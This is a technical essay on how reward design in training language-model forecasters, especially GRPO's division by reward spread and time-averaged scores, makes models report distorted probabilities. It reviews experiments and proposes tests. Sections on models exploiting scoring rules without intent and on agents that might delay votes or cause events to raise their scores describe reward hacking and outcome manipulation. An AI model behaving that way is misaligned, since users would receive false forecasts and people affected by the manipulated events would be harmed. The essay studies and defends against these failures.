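A developer can reward every forecast with a proper score, fix the dates in advance and still train a model to report false probabilities. The original version of GRPO divides each reward by the spread of rewards across attempts at the same question. That spread depends on how the question resolved, so the division weights rewards differently for different outcomes. This typically pushes reports towards 0% or 100%. Experiments have found this effect in several language models, and these experiments are the closest thing to direct evidence that such models learn tilted reports.

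### Subtracting the mean

GRPO first subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward. This also looks suspicious, because the mean depends heavily on the outcome. If four attempts give Yes probabilities of 75%, 80%, 80% and 85%, their mean Brier reward is −0.04 after a Yes and −0.64 after a No.

The subtraction is harmless because it changes every attempt's reward by the same amount, which doesn't affect the average update. The probabilities of all possible reports must add up to 100%, so an update that makes some reports more likely makes others less likely. If all reports earned the same reward, these changes would cancel out on average.

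The group's mean also includes the attempt's own reward, with weight 1/*G* in a group of *G* attempts. The first part of Proposition 2 in *AlphaBet* shows that this only multiplies the average update by 1 − 1/*G*. With 16 attempts, the average update points in the same direction and is 15/16 as large.

The argument fails if an attempt's reward depends on the other attempts, as Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) show in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. For example, a developer could reward each attempt for the accuracy of the group's average forecast, which might seem sensible for a system that averages several answers. Every attempt would then earn the same reward, so subtracting the group mean would leave zero and the model would learn nothing.

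### Dividing by the spread

The original GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Let σ₁ be that standard deviation if the answer is Yes, and σ₀ if it is No. In a large group, the division gives the rewards a weight of 1/σ₁ after a Yes and 1/σ₀ after a No. Putting these weights into the odds formula gives the best report:

*p* / (1 − *p*) = *q* / (1 − *q*) × σ₀ / σ₁

This is the yes-or-no case of the second part of Proposition 2. If a question has several possible outcomes, and outcome *k* has an honest probability of *q*ₖ, the effective target is

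target for *k* = (*q*ₖ / σₖ) / (sum of *q*ⱼ / σⱼ over all outcomes *j*)

The target matches the honest probabilities only if the rewards have the same spread under every outcome. (In practice, the software adds a small constant to the standard deviation so that it never divides by zero. The examples here ignore it.)

Suppose the true chance is 80% and the model's reports cluster near it. The spread of the rewards then depends on how steeply the score changes around 80%. The table shows how much the score rises or falls when a report is one percentage point higher.

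| Score | Gain if Yes | Loss if No | Ratio of loss to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.004 | 0.016 | 4 |
| Log | 0.0125 | 0.05 | 4 |

Under both scores, the rewards vary four times as much after a No as after a Yes. The ratio of the weights is therefore 4, which turns the honest odds of 4 to 1 into 16 to 1, or 94%.

No other smooth proper score would avoid this. An honest report of 80% can be the best one only if the gain from raising it slightly, which comes 80% of the time, exactly offsets the loss, which comes 20% of the time, so the loss must be four times the gain. In general, the ratio of loss to gain is *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability around which the reports cluster. Turtel and colleagues' comparison of proper scores as rewards includes two from a family that can emphasize any chosen range of probabilities, but the emphasis multiplies the gain and the loss equally,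 so it cancels out of the ratio.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the loss and the gain the same size. When the true chance is 80%, a higher report gains four times for every time it loses, and the losses are no longer large enough to offset the gains. In the earlier example, the rewards for the four attempts have a standard deviation of 0.014 after a Yes and 0.057 after a No. The last two columns give the average push each report receives at the same 80% chance.

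| Report | Brier reward minus mean, if Yes | Brier reward minus mean, if No | Average push, mean subtracted | Average push, also divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | −0.021 | +0.079 | −0.001 | −0.92 |
| 80% | +0.001 | +0.001 | +0.001 | +0.07 |
| 85% | +0.019 | −0.081 | −0.001 | +0.77 |

If the algorithm only subtracts the mean, training makes only the honest report more likely, but if it also applies the division, training pushes by far the most strongly toward a report of 85%.

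The formula for the target assumes a large group, but small groups have the same problem. In a group of two, as Gao and colleagues note, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the two forecasts are 80% and 99%. Whenever the event happens, the 99% forecast gets the higher reward. When it doesn't, the 99% forecast gets a much lower reward, but after the division this counts no more than a slightly lower one would.

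### A target that moves

Once the reports move towards 94%, the spreads and the target both change. The next table shows these changes for an event with a true chance of 80%.

| Where the reports cluster | Ratio of the weights | Effective target |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 80% |
| 80% | 4 | 94% |
| 94% | 16 | 98.5% |
| 98.5% | 64 | 99.6% |

Each time the reports catch up with the target, the target's odds are multiplied by 4 again. The honest report is stable only if the true chance is exactly 50%. Even for an event with a 55% chance, the target is 60% when the reports cluster at 55%, and the reports would eventually approach 100%. If the true chance is below 50%, the reports move towards 0% instead.

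With more than two outcomes, the distortion can make the forecast overconfident, flatten it, or move probability from one outcome to another, according to AlphaBet. Suppose the honest probabilities for three candidates are 50%, 40% and 10%. The attempts split 90% between the first two in slightly different ways, but all give the third almost exactly 10%. If the third candidate wins, all the attempts receive nearly the same Brier reward, so the spread is small and the weight is large. This raises the effective target for that candidate from 10% to about 50%.

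The same division is less dangerous in mathematics, where each answer is right or wrong. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that for such pass-or-fail rewards, too, the division is the only step that changes the objective. If a model solves a problem with probability *s*, the division gives that problem a weight of 1/√(*s*(1 − *s*)), so a problem it solves 1% of the time counts about five times as much as one it solves half the time. This changes which problems the model learns from most, but the correct answer still earns the highest reward. A forecasting question, however, can resolve either way, so weighting the outcomes differently changes which forecast is best.

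### Experiments with random outcomes

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) first tested the effect on artificial data. They created 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories and gave each category its own random rate of Yes answers. They then trained a minimal model that learned, for each category, how often to give each of 99 possible reports, from 1% to 99%. The reward was the log score.

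With the original GRPO, the model ended up reporting 99% for every category with a true rate above one half and 1% for every category below it, as expected from the moving target. Without the division, the reports closely matched the true rates.

Bereket and Leskovec then trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on results from a real biology experiment. The model had to estimate the probability that reducing the activity of one gene would strongly affect a group of others. They tested it on genes whose results it had not seen in training.

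The next table gives the results, along with those of two other algorithms, RLOO and PPO, which don't divide by the spread. RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other attempts, and PPO trains a second model to estimate the expected reward. Calibration error is the average gap between the reported probabilities and how often the events happened.

| Algorithm | Calibration error, artificial data | Accuracy, artificial data | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, genes |
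|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy hardly changed, because here it measures only whether the report was on the correct side of 50%. A developer who monitored only accuracy would have missed the problem.

Bereket and Leskovec also explain how the process starts. If a model's reports are spread evenly from 1% to 99%, the rewards vary equally after a Yes and after a No, and there is almost no tilt. The reports first move towards the true probability. As they cluster there, the rewards start to vary more after one outcome than the other, and the reports begin to overshoot the true probability.

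The gene experiment fits this account. With the original GRPO, the reward on validation data began to fall early in training, while the other three algorithms were still improving late in their runs. Bereket and Leskovec deliberately tested GRPO at the same late stage as the others to see where its reports would end up. The error of 0.292 therefore comes from late in training, and a developer who stopped GRPO at its best validation score would have had a better model.

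The experiments used only the log score. Bereket and Leskovec calculated the average pushes for the Brier score and found a similar bias, but they did not train a model with that score.

### AlphaBet's test on real forecasts

AlphaBet makes the missing comparison. The team trained GLM-4.5-Air four times on its forecasting tasks, twice with a Brier reward and twice with a log reward. The two runs for each reward differed only in whether they used the division. The next table shows the results after 39 training steps, on four forecasts for each of the 797 test tasks.

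| Reward | Divided by spread? | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Invalid answers out of 3,188 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

With the division, training worsened the model's Brier score from 0.731 to about the score for assigning equal probabilities to every option (0.771). Both scores got worse under both rewards, so the problem was not specific to the score used in training.

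Invalid answers also contribute to the gap in the Brier pair. Each one gets the worst possible Brier score, 2, and the version with the division gave 121 of them. Leaving out both versions' invalid answers reduces the gap from 0.090 to about 0.04. The same exclusion leaves the gap in the log pair at about 0.09.

On the forecasts that were valid in both versions, how often the option rated most likely was correct did not differ significantly. AlphaBet also splits the Brier score into calibration and the ability to distinguish likely outcomes from unlikely ones. Most of the damage was to calibration. The versions trained with the division gave the option they rated most likely a higher probability than its success rate justified, as the theory predicts when the most likely outcomes have the smallest spreads.

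The theory doesn't describe this training exactly, because it assumes that all attempts in a group have the same evidence, whereas each of AlphaBet's attempts runs its own searches. Each version also had only one training run, although the two pairs agree.

Dividing by the spread also magnifies the updates from questions on which the attempts nearly agree, where small differences may be mostly noise. The magnified noise could harm the model even without a tilt towards either answer, and this explanation is harder to rule out.

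A further training run could separate the two effects. After the model has made its attempts at a question, the developer can calculate the rewards they would earn under each possible outcome, and the standard deviation of those rewards for each outcome. Dividing by the average of these standard deviations would still rescale each question's rewards, but by the same amount whatever the outcome. In the four-attempt example, the average push would be about +0.035 for the two 80% reports and −0.035 for the other two, so the honest report would again be the best. If a model trained this way was well calibrated, the tilt would be the likely cause of the overconfidence.

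### Why forecasting teams dropped the division

Turtel's team ran into the problem while training on Polymarket questions. With the original GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. Many of the forecasts with the original GRPO were exactly 0% or 100%. One question asked whether President Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times during a press appearance with President Macron. The model trained with the division wrote in its reasoning that this was extremely unlikely and answered 0.000.

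A large share of extreme forecasts doesn't prove overconfidence, because some questions have nearly certain answers. But a forecast of exactly 0% for something merely unlikely is a clear mistake. Turtel and colleagues also attribute the problem to the division, because it shrinks the rare large losses that normally discourage overconfidence. Dropping the division didn't solve everything. Some of the new model's answers switched between English and Chinese or broke off into gibberish, so the team added penalties for such answers when it trained on a larger set of questions.

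When Turtel and colleagues later compared five proper scores, they left out the division. They also left out the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, which would trade accuracy against similarity to the old forecasts. All five rewards lowered the calibration error, from 0.110 before training to between 0.043 and 0.095. Training without the division can therefore improve calibration, but they did not test a version with the division for comparison.

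Chandak and colleagues dropped the division from OpenForecaster's training to keep updates stable when the rewards in a group are nearly equal. They don't mention its effect on honest reporting, so a developer who keeps updates stable in another way might restore the division without realizing that it changes the best report.

Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) report a possible counterexample in *Do Your Own Research*. They trained a model with GRPO and a Brier reward on 2,113 Polymarket questions, and its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. However, they don't specify whether the training included the division. Even if it did, the run lasted only 33 steps, and a short run could improve a poorly calibrated model before its reports overshoot.

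### What carries over to time averages

The same odds formula describes both distortions. An open-period average that gives Yes four times the weight of No would also move the best report from 80% to 94%. The experiments add evidence that training moves language models towards such distorted reports. Nobody told these models that the weights were unequal, and they did not need to work out the formula, because the updates favored overconfident reports and so made them more common.

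Gao and colleagues provide more precise evidence from a different task. They trained a model with 9 billion parameters to choose among four lettered answers, with a bonus for giving a different answer from the other attempts. Subtracting the mean distorts the objective here, and the theory predicts how often the trained model should give each answer. In all 12 runs with an exact prediction, the differences between the predicted and actual shares, summed over the four answers, came to at most 0.018. The model therefore followed the distorted objective almost exactly, although it was choosing answers rather than stating probabilities.

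The two distortions also differ, which limits the comparison. The division pushes forecasts up for likely events and down for unlikely ones, while an open-period average pushes forecasts on every by-date question towards the answer that can come early. The distortion from the division also grows as the model's reports become more extreme, whereas the one from an open-period average depends on when questions end, so the target stays at 94% once the model reaches it.

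A model can also learn from the division more easily, because it affects nearly every question in the same way. A model would have to recognize by-date questions and estimate how soon each event might happen to exploit an open-period average fully. None of these experiments tested whether a model can learn to do this.

The division can even hide a time weight. All attempts in a group share the same outcome and the same closing date. If a developer divides each reward by the number of weeks the question was open, that number is the same for the whole group, and dividing by the spread cancels it. Take the event with a 10% chance of happening after two weeks, on a question that otherwise stays open for 52. If the early reports cluster at 10%, the effective target depends on both choices:

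| Reward for an early forecast | Mean subtracted | Also divided by spread |
|---|---|---|
| Brier reward | 10% | 1% |
| Brier reward divided by the weeks the question was open | 74% | 1% |

A developer who drops the division to protect the proper score would therefore bring back the full effect of the time weight. The cancellation also works only for weights that multiply the reward. If the developer instead draws one random date from the time each question was actually open, 74% of the early training tasks have the answer Yes. Dividing by the spread doesn't change that share. Because the share is above one half, the moving target would eventually push the early reports towards 100%.

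## What a trained forecaster could learn and how to test for it

A flaw in the reward changes a model's forecasts only if the model can learn to exploit it during training. The table compares the evidence that models would learn each of the main distortions. "Shown" means researchers trained language models under the flawed reward and measured the false reports. "Predicted" means a false report has the best expected reward, but the training experiments described so far don't test whether a model learns to give it. "Conjecture" means the model would also need opportunities those experiments didn't provide.

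| Rule or practice | Direction of the tilt | Questions affected | What the model must notice | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing rewards by their spread (original GRPO) | Usually towards 0% or 100% | Nearly all uncertain questions | Which answer is more likely | Shown |
| Open-period average, or one random date from the time the question was open | Towards the answer that can come early, mostly at the start | By-date | The wording, the opening date and the time left | Predicted |
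| Retroactive closing with scheduled-period weights | Away from the answer that can come early, mostly near the deadline | By-date | The wording and the time left | Predicted |
| Retroactive closing with full points | Towards the early answer at first, away from it later | By-date | The wording, the opening date and the time left | Predicted |
| Cancelling more No answers than Yes answers | Towards Yes | Those where a No is hard to establish | Signs that nobody could confirm a No | Predicted |
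| Training on whatever has resolved | Towards Yes if the deadline is after the collection date | By-date | The deadline | Predicted, though a small model has learned other clues from question wording |
| Discounting later rewards | Towards the answer that can come early | By-date | The wording and the time left | Predicted |
| Crediting a forecast with later scores | Depends on the question | Those with several forecast dates | Nothing extra, if it repeats old numbers | Predicted for models that repeat old numbers |
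| Scheduled-period average, with zeros after an early end | None in reports, but possibly in actions | Those whose ending the model can influence | How its actions affect the ending | Conjecture |

### Learning without intent

People sometimes exploit a scoring rule on purpose. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who tried to "deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning". A model can exploit a scoring rule without planning to. If high early probabilities on by-date questions score better on average, training updates will make them more common, just as division by the spread made extreme reports more common. The model may reason only about recent news and past frequencies, without mentioning the score.

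The update can tie this habit to anything in the prompt. The words "before March 1" identify a by-date question, and today's date gives the time left. *AlphaBet* provides some evidence that training changes how a model responds to the question text alone. Without any news articles, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.765 and the untrained model 0.801. This was a real improvement on later events, but training could introduce a tilt into a model's default answers in the same way.

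Developers can also select a tilted model even if they train only with a proper reward. Suppose they train twenty versions and keep the one with the best open-period average. The versions will differ by chance, and this selection will favor one that happens to give high early probabilities.

### Reasons the tilt might stay small

Forecasting rewards are noisy, so a small advantage might not affect what a model learns. In the example of an event with a 10% chance of happening after two weeks, the best report's advantage over the honest one reaches two standard errors after about 70 independent questions. In the 365-day example, where the risk is spread evenly, it takes about 870 if we compare only first-day forecasts. Large enough data sets exist, since Mantic trained on about 10,000 by-date questions, though its reward didn't average over time. But thousands of questions may depend on the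 same election or war, leaving far fewer independent results to learn from.

Incorrect answers in the training data add noise and also pull forecasts towards 50%, which could partly hide a tilt or resemble one. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for one system that looks up outcomes automatically. If such a system records 5% of "yes" outcomes as "no" and 5% of "no" outcomes as "yes", the best forecast to report for an event with a 1% chance is about 6%.

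Another reason for doubt is that a flawed average may affect only a few questions, but this limits the distortion only if the model can't tell which ones they are. The affected questions have by-date wording, which is usually easy to recognize. Suppose every event has a 20% chance, and a Yes counts 2.5 times as much as a No on one question in five. A model that can't tell which questions are affected would do best by reporting 25% on every question. A model that can tell would do best by reporting 38% on the affected questions and 20% on the others.

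The tilt depends on the number of forecast dates rather than the number of days, so even short questions can be tilted. On a seven-day question with daily forecasts and a 20% chance of the event spread evenly over the week, the best first-day report under an open-period average is 39%. A question with only one forecast date, as in FutureWorld, has no time average and so no tilt.

Training also changes a model's answers gradually. If all of a model's attempts at a question are between 8% and 15%, training provides no direct evidence that 74% would score higher. The update can only reinforce the answers near 15%, and later attempts start from there. Several of the training runs described earlier lasted between 33 and 128 steps, which may be too few to reach the highest-scoring report.

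Stopping early helps only if the developer uses a proper score to decide when to stop. In *AlphaBet*'s runs with the division, the developer would have seen the problem in either the Brier or the log score. An open-period average could keep improving as the tilt grew.

### Forecasting after training

A learned tilt can continue without a reward because the model's parameters stop changing when training ends. For example, *AlphaBet*'s models trained with the division were overconfident on test events where their forecasts earned no reward.

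A tilt on by-date questions might carry over less reliably to users' questions, because users rarely say when a question "opened" and may ask "How likely is a ceasefire by June?" instead of copying a platform's format. *AlphaBet*'s improvements did carry over from Polymarket events to the separate FutureX benchmark, which suggests that reporting habits aren't confined to one source of questions. But if the training prompts described the scoring rule, the model might learn to exaggerate only when a prompt mentions that rule, so testers should ask the same questions with and without a description of it.

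### Agents that can influence the ending

An agent that can send emails, arrange meetings or publish text may be able to affect when a question ends. Averaging scores over the scheduled period keeps the agent's reports honest but can still give it a reason to influence the end date. The days after an early ending score zero, so a forecaster who is earning points gains if the question stays open, and one who is losing points gains if it ends.

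Suppose a committee will vote on a proposal sometime in the next ten weeks. An agent forecasts the result every week and also schedules the committee's meetings. The chance of approval is 30% regardless of when the vote takes place, and the agent honestly reports 30%. Under Metaculus's baseline score, it expects about +12 points for each week, before dividing by the scheduled period, so it gains by delaying the vote. If its score were instead a sum of negative Brier scores, it would expect −0.21 for each forecast and gain by bringing the vote forward.

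Adding 0.25 to every Brier reward would change the −0.21 to +0.04 and give the agent a reason to delay. The constant doesn't affect which report is best, so a developer who checks only whether the score is proper could miss this change. Dividing by the number of weeks the question was open would make the agent indifferent to the timing of this vote, but it would bring back the tilt on by-date questions.

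An agent that can decide the outcome has even more to gain. Suppose it reports 99% on a 100-day by-date question and then causes the event. With a scheduled-period baseline score, it would earn about 10 points by acting on day 10 and 99 by waiting until the last day. It could also earn 99 points by reporting 1% throughout and preventing the event.

Economists and computer scientists studied this problem before language models could forecast. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) describes work by Shi, Conitzer and Guo on prediction markets whose participants can affect the outcome. For example, employees who bet on a product's launch date may be able to delay the launch. Shi and colleagues derived scoring rules that give participants no reason to take such harmful actions.

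Advice can have the same effect as action. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an expert who recommends an action to a company and predicts the result. The company always follows the recommendation. If it rewards only the accuracy of the prediction, the expert does best by recommending the action whose result is easiest to predict. Suppose the best action has four equally likely results and another action is certain to have a bad result. On their version of the Brier score, where higher is better, an honest prediction earns an average of 0.25 for the best action and 1 for the bad one.

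Their solution in effect gives the expert shares in the project, so that the expert benefits when it goes well. The company can then get honest recommendations and an honest estimate of the project's expected value. But they prove that the company can't also strictly reward honesty about other details, such as the probability of one particular result. A developer may find it simpler to keep the forecasting model separate from any agent that can act on the events.

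The forecasting experiments described here include no reported case of a language model trying to change an outcome or its timing. This is weak evidence that models wouldn't do so, because most of the experiments used events that were already over. FutureWorld uses live questions, but its four attempts at each question share one real outcome. If one attempt changed the time at which a question ended, the rewards of all four would change, and subtracting the group's mean would remove any change they had in common. An attempt that caused an event and predicted it would still gain an advantage over the others. If each attempt had its own simulated world, training would reward both kinds of influence. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists feedback between forecasts and outcomes as a problem for future research.

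### Checking nested deadlines

An event that happens within 30 days has also happened within 60 and 90 days, so its probability can't fall as the deadline moves later. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes a test of the general rule that if one event implies another, the forecaster should not give the first a higher probability.

A model can pass this test and still be badly tilted. Let *f*(*k*) be the chance that the event first happens on day *k*, and *S*(*D*) the chance that it hasn't happened by day *D*. On the first day, the best report under an open-period average has these odds:

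*D* × [*f*(1)/1 + *f*(2)/2 + … + *f*(*D*)/*D*] / *S*(*D*)

With a later deadline, *D* is larger, the sum is at least as large, and *S*(*D*) is no larger. The tilted reports are therefore always in the right order. Suppose an event has a constant daily risk that adds up to 10% over 30 days:

| First-day report | Within 30 days | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10% | 19% | 27% |
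| Best under an open-period average | 31% | 54% | 68% |

The tilted reports are nearly the same as honest reports of a 31% risk every 30 days, which would be 31%, 53% and 68%, so even a test of how steeply the probabilities rise would probably not detect the problem.

A better test changes the opening date and keeps the event the same. Suppose nothing has happened by day 31, and the tester asks whether the event will happen in the next 30 days. One prompt describes a new question, and the other describes a 60-day question that opened 30 days ago. The event and deadline are the same, so the honest answer to both is 10%. Under an open-period average, the reports with the best expected score are 31% for the new question and 13% for the old one. The tester doesn't need to know the outcomes, but the test works only if the model saw opening dates in training. Otherwise the model could learn a tilt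 based only on the time left and give both prompts the same inflated answer.

Asking a question in reverse can also help show what a model has learned. If a model fully exploited an open-period average, its errors on whether a minister will leave and whether the minister will stay would cancel, so the two probabilities would still add up to 100%. A model that had only learned to favor Yes after words like "before" might overstate both probabilities, which would then add up to more than 100%.

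Ordinary inconsistency complicates these tests. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 with web search on groups of related questions, including nested events such as a candidate winning by at least 5% and by at least 1%. On average, the model's probability for the narrower event exceeded its probability for the broader one by 1.9 percentage points, counting correctly ordered pairs as zero. Its probabilities for opposite events should have summed to 100%, but the sums were off by a root mean square of about 22 percentage points.

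The nested events weren't specifically deadlines, and the measure for opposites doesn't show whether the totals were too high or too low. A tester looking for a tilt needs the average signed difference, in which random errors in both directions tend to cancel. Averaging several answers to each question also helps, and doing so over ten runs of the forecaster reduced the ordering errors by 53%.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues trained a second model to read the reasoning behind the related forecasts and reconcile them. This reduced the ordering errors by 83% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Adjusting the numbers until they were consistent removed every ordering error but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Consistent forecasts can still be wrong, like the tilted ones in the table, so testers should examine the original, uncorrected forecasts.

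### Checking how forecasts change

An honest forecaster can't expect their probability to rise or fall on average, because they would already have included any change they expected. For the 60-day question in the table, the honest forecast starts at 19%. After 30 days, there is a 10% chance that the event has happened and the forecast is 100%, and a 90% chance that it hasn't and the forecast has fallen to 10%, so the average is still 19%. The tilted forecast starts at 54% and falls to 13% if nothing happens, so its average after 30 days is only 22%.

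A tester can measure this average change across many questions. The sample must include questions that have already resolved Yes, counted as a final probability of 100%, because even honest forecasts should usually have fallen on the questions that are still open.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applies a related test to changes in probability within a single piece of reasoning. GPT-4o rated how strongly each step favored Yes. When models reasoned step by step, a higher starting probability predicted a larger increase in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. On forecasting questions, starting 10 points higher predicted an additional increase of about 0.4 points per step. The models tended to reinforce their first opinion, and the settings with more predictable changes had worse Brier scores.

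Their main measure would not be enough to detect a tilt over time, because it captures how changes vary with the starting probability. Forecasts could all fall by 20 points and still score a perfect zero, so the tester also needs the average change. If a model also reinforces its first opinion across dates, an early exaggeration could persist into later weeks, when even an open-period average no longer rewards it.

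Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, tested more directly how models change their forecasts over time. They asked six small models for a probability before and after showing them a headline, using 1,613 pairs of Metaculus questions and headlines. When the models stated their probabilities, the direction of change (up, down or none) matched the Metaculus crowd's in only 22% to 35% of cases. The changes were also too small.

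The answer format may explain part of this result. The models answered on a ten-point scale, while any change in the crowd's forecast counted as a move, so a model could match a change from 60% to 62% only by moving a full step. When the researchers asked only for the direction, the best model agreed with the crowd 49% of the time. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, so these figures are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. But FutureSim found a similar problem in much stronger agents, which relied too heavily on weak initial forecasts.

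### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

Calibration tests can measure a tilt directly once the answers are known. The tester should separate by-date questions from those with a fixed resolution date, then group the forecasts by probability and by the share of the scheduled period remaining. For example, one group could be forecasts of 15% to 25% made in the first tenth of the period. If an open-period average caused a tilt, the by-date events in this group would happen less often than forecast, and the gap would be smaller for forecasts made closer to the deadline. Forecasts on fixed-date questions would not show this pattern.

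The tester should select questions by their scheduled deadline, as developers should when choosing training questions. Each question should contribute only one forecast to a group, because repeated forecasts on one question share the same outcome. When probabilities are around 20%, detecting a difference of five percentage points between the two types takes about 510 independent questions of each type, with a threshold of two standard errors.

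A gap between the two types wouldn't prove that training caused it. Hoga and Lehmann found a similar gap in human forecasts on Metaculus, where the averaging rule doesn't reward it, and a model may have learned the same habit from human writing. The best comparison is a second copy of the model, trained on the same questions with a scheduled-period reward.

Models can also be too cautious in general. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compares models' forecasts with market prices and finds that the models usually gave less extreme probabilities. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave probabilities near 100%, even when the market was nearly certain. The comparison covers only events that happened, so it can't show whether this caution was justified. A model that avoids extremes would overstate the chance of unlikely events, which could look like a tilt towards Yes.

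Calibration alone can also favor uninformative forecasts. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, where giving each a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated. Giving five front-runners 10% each is more useful if one of them wins, but appears worse calibrated in that single conclave. Testers should therefore report a proper score alongside calibration.

They can also score the same forecasts with both averages. In Sempere and Lawsen's four-day example, extremized forecasts beat honest ones under the open-period average but lose by 0.158 to 0.154 under the scheduled-period average. If two versions of a model swap ranks when the average changes, the apparent improvement may come from the averaging rule. The two averages differ even for an honest forecaster, so testers should compare how the versions rank under each average, not just one version's scores.

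To estimate the size of a tilt, the tester can multiply the odds of every by-date forecast by the same number and find the number that gives the best scheduled-period average. For an honest, well-calibrated forecaster, that number is close to 1. If it is 0.5 for the model trained with an open-period average and 1 for its twin, the first model's odds are about twice as high as they should be.

### A simulation with known event rates

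On real questions nobody knows the true probability, but a simulation can provide it. The following experiment would test whether a language model learns a tilt from time averages:

1. Invent 20 types of machine and give each a fixed daily chance of breaking down, between 1% and 10%. The prompts name the type but not its rate, so the model has to learn the rate from outcomes.
2. Create 10,000 questions of the form "This machine started on day 1. Will it break down by the end of day 8?", with deadlines of 4, 8 or 16 days. Draw a random breakdown date for each machine. The question ends on that date or at the deadline, whichever comes first.
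3. Create 10,000 control questions about a ball drawn from an urn on the final day. Name 20 types of urn, each with a fixed share of red balls. These questions can't end early.
4. Ask for a forecast on every day a question is open, including the day of a breakdown. State the current day, but don't mention the scoring rule.
5. Train three copies of the same model. For the first, divide each negative Brier score by the scheduled number of days. For the second, divide it by the number of days the question was open. For the third, leave the score undivided but train on only one random day from the time the question was open.
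6. Use GRPO with 16 attempts per forecast, the same outcome for all 16, and no division by the spread of rewards. Adjust the step sizes so that all three copies receive updates of similar average size.
7. Test the copies on new questions with unfamiliar wording and with deadlines of 6 and 12 days as well as the original ones.

Hiding the rates matters because, if the prompt gave the daily chance, a capable model could calculate the honest answer in all 16 attempts, and GRPO would have no differences to reinforce.

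If a machine has a daily risk of *h*, the honest probability on day *t* is 1 − (1 − *h*)^(*D* − *t* + 1). For a machine with a 5% daily risk and a deadline of 8 days, the theory predicts these reports:

| Day, if the machine still works | Honest, and best for the first copy | Best for the second and third copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 60% |
| 3 | 26% | 38% |
| 5 | 19% | 23% |
| 8 | 5% | 5% |

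Anyone can check the scoring program before training a model by drawing 100,000 breakdown dates for this machine and scoring both sets of forecasts for all eight days. With scheduled-period scoring, the honest forecasts should average about 0.133 and the tilted ones about 0.147. With open-period scoring, the honest forecasts should average about 0.210 and the tilted ones about 0.189.

If the second and third copies move towards the last column on machine questions but stay accurate on urns, they have learned to apply the tilt only where it raises their score. If their forecasts for urns rise as well, they have learned a general preference for Yes. If all three copies stay close to the honest probabilities, the tilt may be too hard to learn in a run of that length, so the tester should continue training before concluding that models don't learn it.
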